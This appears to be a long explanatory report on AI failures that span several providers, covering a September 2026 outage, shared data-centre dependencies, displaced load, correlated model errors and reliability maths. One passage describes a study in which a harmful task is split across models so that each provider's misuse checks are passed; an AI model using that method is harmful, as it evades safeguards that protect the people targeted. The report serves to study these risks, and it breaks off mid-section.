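# Who should test failures that span the services of several AI providers

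## What is a failure that spans several AI providers, and why can separate tests miss it?

A cross-provider failure is one that involves the services of two or more AI providers and that tests of any one of them alone would miss. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that offers others an AI model or a service built on one. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, that uses a provider's AI in its own work or products. Cross-provider failures can be mundane, as when several services go offline on the same morning, or strange, as when two software agents from different companies behave well alone but badly together.

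Providers test their own models before release, but those tests don't extend beyond the provider's own service. When several services fail together, the reason can remain unclear even afterwards. For example, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, and no public information established whether the outages had a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). It is still an open question who should look for such failures in advance.

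### The layers of an AI service

A chatbot's answer depends on several layers of technology that usually belong to different companies. The lowest layer is the data centre, a building that houses the computers on which models run. Many providers rent this computing capacity from a cloud company. When Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) examined outage records up to August 2024 in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI both used Google's. The next layer is the model, and above it is the interface, which includes a website or app for people and an API (a channel for requests from other software).

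The deployer's application comes next. The coding tool Cursor, for example, runs on models from several providers. International Business Times reported in *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* that Cursor's maker blamed faults at Grok and Claude for its own trouble in September. Like many companies, Cursor's maker is both a deployer of other firms' models and a provider to its own customers.

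Between the application and the models there is often a gateway, a program that sends each request to one of several providers and can switch when one of them fails. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) points out that the usual model benchmarks treat the gateway as if it had no effect on the results. Both authors work for a company in the gateway business, so they have an interest in the subject, but the faults they describe are concrete. In one, two processes updated the same conversation at once and part of it was lost, even though every request was marked as successful. No test of the model would have caught this fault, because the model was working correctly.

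*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as a model plus two kinds of software. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, in a loop of planning, acting and observing. A scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. Agents become linked whenever one can affect what another does or knows. Even a shared calendar can link them, even if nobody intended it to.

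### Four kinds of failure

A fault in one widely used model falls just outside the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. This makes the model a serious single point of failure, but its provider could in principle find the fault by testing its own model. The report also warns of a risk that does span providers, because models that different developers built separately may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

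A *shared dependency* is a data centre, cloud, network, software component or legal permission that several providers rely on. Suppose two chatbots from different providers run in the same data centre, and a cooling fault there takes both offline. A hospital that pays for the second chatbot as a backup to the first would lose both at once.

*Displaced load* is the extra demand on one provider when users leave another that has failed. For example, if one provider goes down, thousands of deployers' systems could redirect their requests to a competitor. Even if the competitor was healthy and had passed load tests based on its own busiest day, it could then start to reject requests too.

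Software can make such a surge worse than people would, because programs act at the same time. Pandey and Singh saw this on a small scale with a single provider. After a momentary error, 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval, hit the provider's request limit together each time, and permanently lost a quarter of their requests.

Errors are *correlated* when different models make the same mistake more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject the same two of ten excellent candidates. Each company sees an ordinary error rate of 20%, but those two candidates are left without a job.

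An *interaction failure* arises between AI agents that each work as intended alone. For example, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order with a "deadline" field, which the buyer uses for the delivery date and the supplier uses for the dispatch date. Both agents follow their instructions correctly, but the goods arrive late.

These categories are useful, but some failures don't fit neatly into any of them. *ContinuityBench*, a 2026 benchmark that accompanies *FailureAtlas*, examines what happens when a gateway switches a conversation from a failed provider to a working one. According to *ContinuityBench*, existing gateways pass on only the current message, so the replacement model answers without the earlier conversation. This looks most like an interaction failure, except that the intermediary is a routing program rather than an agent.

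*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can also deliberately misuse several models together by dividing a harmful task into parts and giving each part to the model best suited to it. In one version, a weaker model works on the harmful task, sends only harmless-looking questions to a stronger model, and uses the answers. The stronger model's provider never sees what the answers are for, and each provider can truthfully report that its own model passed its misuse tests.

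### Why testing one provider at a time misses them

Anyone testing a single service has to hold everything outside it fixed. In the load test, the tester assumes a pattern of demand. In the accuracy test, they ignore what other models would have answered, and in the agent test, they supply a well-behaved partner or none. These simplifications are sensible for a provider studying its own product, but they remove the conditions under which cross-provider failures occur.

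In the hiring example, suppose three models each fail 20% of people. If their errors are independent, all three fail 0.8% of people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they fail exactly the same people, the figure is 20%. If no two models ever fail the same person, it is zero. Testing each model separately would show a 20% error rate in all three cases.

Toups and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a failure matrix. It has a row for each person and a column for each model, with a 1 wherever the model got that person wrong. A provider's own test gives the average of one column. Each person needs to know whether their row contains only 1s, and nobody can work that out from column averages.

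Models won't necessarily fix the mistakes they share as they improve. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 and found that cases every other model also got wrong made up 27% of what an improving model could have fixed, but only about 10% of what it did fix. Those systems are old now, but if an incentive caused this pattern, it may still exist, because a provider gets credit for a better average whichever cases the improvement comes from.

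There are also formal results for agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each incapable of reaching a forbidden outcome, can reach it together. In its deliberately small construction, the outcome requires two capabilities, such as reading customer records and sending messages outside the company. Each agent has only one of these, so neither can leak the records until somebody links the two agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method, using two agents that are each safe on every possible input when alone but unsafe once they can send each other numbers.

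These proofs show that certifying each part does not guarantee that the whole is safe. They don't establish how often real combinations fail, which has to be determined by experiment. *Pandora's Toolbox* also observes that a system of agents, viewed as a whole, is just a bigger agent. In principle, then, a combination can be tested as a single agent can, with all the same limits. The hard part is bringing the whole combination together in one test.

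When agents from several organisations work together, no organisation can see how the others' agents work or see their settings or logs, so none can test the combined system. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. A company can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to encounter, perhaps using copies of its own, but then it is partly testing its guesses about other organisations' software.

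There is also usually no one responsible for test results from the combination of provider A, provider B and a deployer's gateway, and no report in which a bad result would appear. Each provider has someone responsible only for the results of its own tests. Researchers have given the problem little attention as well. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers that engaged with the idea that individually safe systems may not be safe collectively, making it the rarest theme in the review.

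### Most failures still have one provider

The available counts suggest that failures spanning several providers cause a small share of the harm from AI. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, the two largest categories under one widely used classification are lack of capability or robustness, with 253 incidents, and fraud and scams, with 193, both of which can occur with a single provider.

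Chu and colleagues found that outages clustered strongly within a provider, but found no correlation between providers. If one Anthropic service failed, the chance that another Anthropic service failed the same day was over 80%. An analysis of four major AI apps by the network-measurement company Ookla, reported in ICTbusiness's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, found that Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51 days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2026. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in mid-2026 and report that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents.

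The evidence is incomplete. The incident categories do not record how many providers were involved, so a cross-provider failure could be filed under "lack of robustness" without anyone noticing. According to a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, most harmful AI incidents go unreported. The records that Chu and colleagues used end two years before September 2026. Even so, the sceptic is probably right about the numbers, and it would be a mistake to cut ordinary tests to fund cross-provider ones.

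The case for adding them is that a cross-provider failure can take away a user's backup. Chu and colleagues conclude from the lack of correlation that users can keep one provider as a backup for another. That is good advice as long as the providers fail separately, but when both fail together, a user who relies on the two of them has no service left.

### Access, authority and coverage

A tester's ability to deal with these failures depends on its access, authority and coverage. *Access* is what the tester can inspect and use, such as public interfaces, model internals, logs, contracts and infrastructure maps. *Authority* is the power to make others share information, take part in a test or fix the problems it finds. *Coverage* is how many of the providers, layers, sectors and countries involved the tester can reach.

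Deep access to one company does not make up for thin coverage of the others. Suppose a tester wants to know whether companies A and B would fail at the same time. A has given the tester everything, including its model internals, its logs and a list of the data centres it rents, while B has given nothing. The tester can learn that A runs mostly out of one building, but no further study of A will show whether B uses that building too. Another tester, with no model access but a list of data centre addresses from each company, could answer the question quickly.

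Even if B relents and hands over its list, and the addresses match, the tester still cannot make either company act on the shared dependency. If the lists came under a confidentiality agreement, the tester also cannot warn the customers who keep B as a backup for A. Greater expertise or a closer look at the models would not help, because the weakest of the three properties limits what the tester can do.

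### What "testing" can mean

People use the word for at least four different jobs, and an actor who is good at one may be useless at another.

Most people think of testing as finding a weakness before it causes a failure. Testers can do this by comparing infrastructure maps, asking many models the same questions, or running several companies' agents together in an enclosed environment. This work depends heavily on access and coverage, and less on authority if the companies cooperate.

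Organisations can rehearse their response to a failure without knowing what will go wrong. A deployer can cut off its main provider for an afternoon and see whether its staff and software cope. Reid and colleagues suggest that when several organisations are involved, they agree in advance on how to respond jointly to an incident such as a data leak. However, a rehearsal can succeed without fixing the underlying weakness.

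To learn from an incident, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). In a cross-provider failure, different companies hold these records, and someone has to combine them. Published post-mortems are a poor substitute because they are rare. In the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected, OpenAI had published a post-mortem for 29 of 365 incidents and Anthropic for 2 of 141.

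Forcing a repair is the job that depends most on authority, and it is unusually difficult when a failure spans providers, because it may be unclear who should fix the fault. If two providers share a vulnerable building, either could move out, but each would prefer that the other did. If two agents disagree about the meaning of "deadline", each company can correctly say that its own agent behaved as it should. Reid and colleagues propose that companies whose agents work together agree in advance, in their contracts, whose reading of a disputed term will prevail.

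## How do outages reach several AI providers at once?

On 3 September 2026, outages hit three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, within about 80 minutes of one another. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to SpaceX, which also calls its AI business SpaceXAI. SpaceX rents computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic. The public evidence points to a shared cause for only two of the three outages, although the timing and the rental arrangement made one easy to suspect.

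### The morning of 3 September

Claude failed first. Anthropic reported errors in its newest models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to WIRED. By 6:41 the company had identified the cause, and at 6:50 it added several older models to the list of those affected, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log.

Next, at 6:30, xAI posted that it was investigating an outage affecting Grok's website, mobile apps and presence on the social network X, and its APIs in the eastern and western United States.

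ChatGPT kept working for more than an hour after that. At about 7:43, a routing error made ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unavailable to some users, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED. OpenAI issued its first public notice at 7:58, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The spokesperson said a fix was in place by 8:17, but OpenAI did not announce it in the status log until 8:50 and kept the incident open until 9:55.

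By 8:25, only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had unusual error rates. Anthropic said the disruption ended at 9:16. Grok did not return to normal until 10:05.

All three were down together for 34 minutes based on the OpenAI spokesperson's times, or 78 minutes based on OpenAI's status log.

The order of the outages mattered for companies with a backup. A company that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve could have lost both at 6:30 and waited nearly three hours for Claude to return. One that kept ChatGPT in reserve had a working backup for over an hour, but may then have lost it too.

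### What the companies confirmed, and what others inferred

SpaceX confirmed that an outage at its "Memphis compute center" had caused Grok's problems, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or say what had broken, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue without saying whose infrastructure it was, and OpenAI blamed the routing error.

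The major cloud and network providers do not appear to have caused the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

The inference that the failure in Memphis caused Claude's is fairly strong. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements from May 2026 that give Anthropic capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. Claude's and Grok's first notices came seven minutes apart. Claude users also received "529 Overloaded" errors, according to the machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), as one would expect if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of its computers.

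It is not certain that the same fault took down both Claude and Grok. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, so "compute partners" may not mean Anthropic. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, which could still fit a shared fault if Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers or SpaceX restored its tenants first. But Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, and Claude had many outages that year that were unrelated to Memphis.

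The other popular theory, which ITPro found among users on X, was that when Claude and Grok went down, their users moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, since ChatGPT failed last. However, IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records that users were seeing "404" errors, which normally mean that a server can't find the requested page. An overloaded server would more typically return a "busy" error or not respond at all.

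OpenAI can also cause this kind of failure on its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that on 14 July 2026 a change to its traffic routing sent too many web requests to too few servers and disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. A surge could still have contributed in September, for example if OpenAI changed its routing to cope with one. OpenAI knows how many requests reached ChatGPT between 6:23 and 7:43, and that number would largely settle whether a surge contributed.

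The most likely explanation is that one fault in Memphis hit both Grok and Claude, and that ChatGPT then failed for a separate reason, but no company has confirmed this. International Business Times reported that none of the three had published a detailed account by the day after the outages. OpenAI has since marked its incident page "Write-up published", while Anthropic's log ends with a short notice that the problem is over.

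### When the cloud or the network fails

The cause is much clearer when a large cloud company fails, because its other customers notice too. On 20 October 2025, a fault struck DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Nine days later, a fault hit Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla counts both as infrastructure shocks that quickly became visible to AI users.

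An AI company can suffer this kind of outage without having changed anything. On 23 July 2026, one of OpenAI's suppliers made a mistake during network maintenance that disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service began to recover after about three and a half hours, but then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk requests) caused a second wave of disruption. The incident lasted almost seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). Testing ChatGPT's own software would have been unlikely to reveal the risk of the second wave, because it came from a safety feature in another company's network. Any other AI provider that used the same supplier in the same region could also have been affected.

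### What user reports can show

Companies disclose so little about outages that researchers often turn to user complaints. The largest such study of AI services is probably Ookla's, which draws on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 about four AI apps (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot) and two cloud platforms (AWS and Azure).

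Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. But ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000.

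Growth in Claude's user base would have pushed more days above Ookla's threshold even if the service had stayed as reliable as before, so the increase does not show an eightfold fall in reliability. Ookla compared each day with the median for the whole period. The early months of 2025, when Claude had far fewer users and almost no reports, lower that median.

The total is also a poor guide to cross-provider failures. Ookla's method counts two days of disruption whether Claude and Gemini both fail on Tuesday or Claude fails on Tuesday and Gemini on Thursday. The difference matters a great deal to a customer who keeps one as a backup for the other.

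Report counts don't measure the size of an outage very well either. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on 3 September, its highest total for the service in over a year. Pulsetic, which also collects user reports, logged a peak of only 11 an hour for ChatGPT that morning, compared with 185 for Claude. ChatGPT's outage looked far larger on Downdetector than on Pulsetic, presumably because the two sites have very different visitors.

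Reports about Gemini also rose that morning, although Google recorded no incident on its status dashboard. Gemini may have had a small fault that Google never announced, or people who had lost ChatGPT may have assumed that every chatbot was down. The reports don't show which explanation is right or where any fault was. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists possible locations, including the application, the login service, the cloud and the routing layer. Faults in any of these can look the same to a user who sees an error message.

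User reports are a good guide to when something went wrong. IsDown received complaints about ChatGPT 16 minutes before OpenAI's official notice. If IsDown was counting from the 7:58 notice, users noticed the fault almost exactly when OpenAI says it began. A public tracker that watched several providers could therefore spot a joint outage quickly, but explaining it would require access to the companies' records.

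### How much difference a shared cause makes

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes, which most customers could tolerate.

If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a data centre they both use, both are down together for 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours. The rest of their downtime still overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes. The total is a little over 4.5 hours a year, about 20 times as much as before, although each provider's own record looks the same.

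This calculation uses the *beta-factor model*, a standard tool in reliability engineering. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each provider is unavailable for a fraction U of the time, the model gives

both down = βU + ((1 − β)U)²

where the first term is the shared downtime and the second is the chance overlap of everything else. With U = 0.005, the shared term dominates even when β is small. If only 1% of downtime is shared, the two providers are down together for about 39 minutes a year, three times the figure for independent outages.

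The formula also shows which repairs are worth making. In the example with β at a tenth, halving all the downtime that the two providers don't share reduces joint downtime by about eight minutes, while halving the shared part reduces it by more than two hours. Adding a third provider that depends on the same data centre barely reduces joint downtime, because the 4.4 hours of shared downtime remain.

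The model's strong assumptions are that the two providers are equally reliable, that a shared cause takes both down completely and for the same length of time, and that all their other outages are independent. Real outages are often partial, and Grok's lasted longer than Claude's. The other outages may not be independent, even without a shared supplier. If both providers fail only during the busiest quarter of the week, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, chance overlap alone rises from 13 minutes a year to about 53.

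Displaced load fits the model particularly badly, because one provider's failure makes the other's more likely. The effect is stronger when most customers have an automatic backup, because a failed provider's demand then moves to a competitor within seconds instead of mostly disappearing for the morning. Backups therefore become somewhat less dependable as more customers use them, unless providers keep enough spare capacity for one another's customers.

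β is hard to estimate for real AI providers. Chu and colleagues found no correlation, which might suggest that β is close to zero, but their records end almost two years before Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX. Shared outages are also rare enough to be easy to miss. If β is a tenth and each outage lasts three hours, the example above produces only one or two joint failures a year, so a few years of records would contain a handful at most. Studying the providers' suppliers is probably a faster way to find a shared cause than waiting for more outage records.

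### When permission is withdrawn

Providers can share a legal dependency as well as a physical one. A government could order every AI company in its country to stop serving advanced models to customers abroad. A foreign hospital that had contracts with two of those companies would then lose access to both companies' most advanced models on the same day, even though every server was running and every status page showed normal service.

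In the model, β here depends on the customer. The order cuts the foreign hospital off from both providers at once, while a hospital in the providers' own country would notice nothing and could go on treating the two companies as independent. Such an order could also last for months, far longer than a cooling failure, and the providers' engineers could do nothing to end it. Displaced load could follow, since all the excluded customers would look for a replacement among the few providers still allowed to serve them.

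A useful backup against this risk would be a provider under a different government, or a model the hospital had already downloaded and could run on its own computers. A technical test of the two original providers would not reveal the need for such a backup. Somebody would have to work out which laws and licences each service depends on, and whether one decision could remove several services.

Private contracts can create a similar dependency. SpaceX's prospectus says that its agreements with Anthropic run until May 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Musk has said of the capacity that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power becomes very scarce, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement during such a shortage. If Google's agreement with SpaceX has a similar clause, SpaceX could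 withdraw capacity from both providers at once.

### The view from insurance

Insurers could face many claims at once if their customers' AI systems fail together. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study based on 50 interviews conducted between July and September. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that the study distinguishes two risks. *Concentration risk* comes from reliance on the same suppliers, so that one interruption affects many organisations. *Correlation risk* comes from AI systems that respond alike, so that they make similar bad decisions while all still running.

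The distinction is useful because concentration and correlation have different remedies. A company can reduce concentration risk by choosing a provider with separate data centres, but the correlation risk remains if the new provider's model makes the same mistakes as the old one. The September outages resulted from concentration, at least for Grok and probably for Claude. Displaced load fits neither category well, since a competitor's customers can overwhelm a provider that neither shares a supplier with that competitor nor resembles it.

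The study does not estimate how often joint failures happen or what they would cost, so it provides no value for β. Of the 50 people interviewed, 36 were Zurich's own executives. Their views are good evidence of what worries a large insurer, but much weaker evidence of how AI providers arrange their infrastructure. The study recommends mapping the models, data sources and infrastructure that supposedly separate systems rely on, which is sensible even without an estimate of the losses.

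### Who could have seen it coming

An outsider could have found part of the September weakness in advance. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was renting capacity at both Colossus sites. Two days before the outage, The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* described engineering concerns at the company's data centres. In the rush to build, some sites had run for months without backup cooling or power, according to a summary of that report in Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus*. Nobody has publicly tied those problems to the fault on 3 September, and SpaceX may have fixed them by then. Still, a customer who used Claude and kept Grok as a backup had reason to ask whether both could fail at once.

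The answers were scattered among several companies:

| Information | Who held it | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Which Claude models ran in Memphis, and how quickly they could move elsewhere | Anthropic | How much of Claude would fail with the site |
| Whether Grok's computers and the rented ones shared power, cooling or network equipment | SpaceX | Whether one fault could stop both services |
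| The state of backup power and cooling at each site | SpaceX | How likely such a fault was |
| ChatGPT's spare capacity, and how its routing behaved under a sudden surge | OpenAI | Whether ChatGPT could absorb its competitors' users |
| Which provider each customer's software would switch to, and how fast | Deployers and gateway companies | How large the surge would be |
| Which organisations relied on Claude and Grok together | Deployers | Who would be left with nothing |

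SpaceX, the landlord, and Anthropic, its tenant, could together have answered the questions about Memphis. Anthropic had a commercial reason to ask about backup power, but little reason to tell its customers that Grok might be a poor backup for Claude. Its customers could have asked, but neither company had to answer. UK financial regulators can demand such information from a supplier only after the Treasury has named it a critical third party.

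Displaced load would have been harder to foresee, because it depended on the plans of thousands of deployers, each of which knew only its own. A company that switched its software from Claude to ChatGPT in a drill would have found ChatGPT working normally, because no one else was switching that day. To estimate the real surge, someone would have had to collect the switching rules from the largest deployers and gateway companies, add up the demand they would send to ChatGPT, and compare it with OpenAI's spare capacity.

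## What have tests across several providers' models and agents found?

A company that keeps a second AI provider in case of outages may also use it to check the first one's answers. The check helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have put the same questions to dozens or hundreds of models and found that the models often make the same mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to some questions being hard. They have much less evidence about agents from different organisations working together, partly because such tests are harder to set up.

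### How to measure shared mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of questions. Researchers therefore often look only at questions both models got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and get 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model misses a fifth of the 200 questions the first one missed, so both are wrong on 40. If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time, or on about 13 questions.

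A company that compares the two models' answers and sends any disagreement to a person would miss those 13 mistakes and catch the first model's other 187. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, instead of a third, the company would miss 24 mistakes. If they were also both wrong on 120 questions instead of 40, it would miss 72.

The rate of matching wrong answers is 60% in both of these last cases, but three times as many mistakes get through in one as in the other. To judge how well one model can check another, a tester therefore needs the number of joint errors as well as the matching rate.

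### Models from different companies share many errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the published answers of several hundred models on two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, includes many proprietary models. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, hosts the other leaderboard, which covers mostly models that anyone can download.

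| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches expected by chance | Average matches when both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

On Helm, 97.5% of model pairs beat chance. Every pair did on Hugging Face, where chance is lower because most questions have ten options. Reid and colleagues apply the 60% figure to all of the more than 350 models, but it comes only from the 71 on Helm.

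Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced how often their errors matched. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an estimated rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

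This complicates the choice of a backup, because people usually want another accurate model. But accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, so an accurate pair may still let fewer mistakes through, even if a larger share of the two models' mistakes match.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. This suggests a hidden connection, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who bought both to compare their answers would have gained almost nothing, and could have discovered this by testing them, without seeing either company's contracts or code.

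Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. If the marker and the model under test make the same mistake, the marker counts the answer as correct. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a marker and found that these markers overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company. The markers underrated more accurate models, because they could not recognise a right answer to a question they got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of marker and model against answers known to be correct. Without these checks, a tester who uses AI markers to compare several providers would get a biased ranking.

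They also simulated a job market using real résumés. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random.

Comparing the result with random choice can overstate the problem, because some applicants are less suited to a job than others. Firms that ranked applicants perfectly would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The simulation therefore doesn't show how many of the 20% deserved an interview, but it does show that 20 firms using various models give an applicant far fewer than 20 separate chances.

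### Forecasts that err in the same direction

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in forecasts by three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro gave them 568 yes-or-no questions with already known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a forecast of 70% for something that did not happen had an error of 0.7.

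The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed.

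Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise. The correlations between the models' errors are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two models each forecast 30% or 70% at random, independently of each other, for events that happen half the time. Both errors would be positive whenever the answer is no and negative whenever it is yes, so the errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any that Spiro found. Spiro compares the results with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and not from the same 568 questions.

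The direction of the errors is more convincing, because all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by about 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would still have given an overestimate of 11 points, since averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. The human forecasters on Metaculus were much more accurate than any of the models.

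Spiro also looked for signs that people on Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro found no clear effect, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

### How much of the overlap comes from hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such findings depend heavily on what the analyst counts as chance. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

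Suppose that in the 1,000-question example, neither model ever misses 750 easy questions, while each has an 80% chance of missing any of the other 250. Each model still gets about 200 wrong, but both now miss about 160 of the same questions, four times the 40 given by the simple calculation. The extra overlap comes entirely from the same questions being hard for both models.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 20% and 10%, two unconnected models will give the same answer on 54% of the questions they both get wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). That is close to the 60% on Helm.

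Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In its simplest form,

chance that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their estimates also allow for tempting wrong options. They then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than the formula predicted. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

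This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the analysis has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models on Helm. They found almost no excess agreement when they analysed these models alone. The excess agreement among OpenAI's models grew as they added other companies' models, whose different answers gave a better estimate of which questions were hard for models in general.

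Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so no amount of data can settle the matter unless the analyst first decides what the baseline may explain. They recommend choosing several reasonable baselines in advance and checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

Some of the original finding survives. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that shared origins explain some of the agreement there. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the method could not detect it. This is unfortunate for customers because Helm has more of the commercial models they would buy.

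For a company that uses one model to check another, the dispute matters mainly when it chooses a remedy. If both models miss the same 160 questions, mistakes will get through whatever the cause. If the models make the same mistakes because they share an origin, a model with a different origin may catch some of them. If the questions are hard for every model, a third provider's model will add little, and the company would do better to have a person check the answers or look them up in a reliable database.

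A provider that studies only its own models can easily mistake a blind spot they all share for a set of hard questions. Finding the blind spot requires testing other companies' models as well, preferably ones built in very different ways.

### Predicting which models will fail together

A customer choosing a second model wants to know which candidates fail differently from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how the models write. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They then used a compression program, which shrinks files by exploiting repeated patterns, to measure how much each pair of models' texts had in common.

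If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. For texts x and y, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. The distance is close to 0 if one text adds almost nothing to the other, and close to 1 if they have no patterns in common. Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou corrected for this by repeating the measurement on scrambled versions of the same texts.

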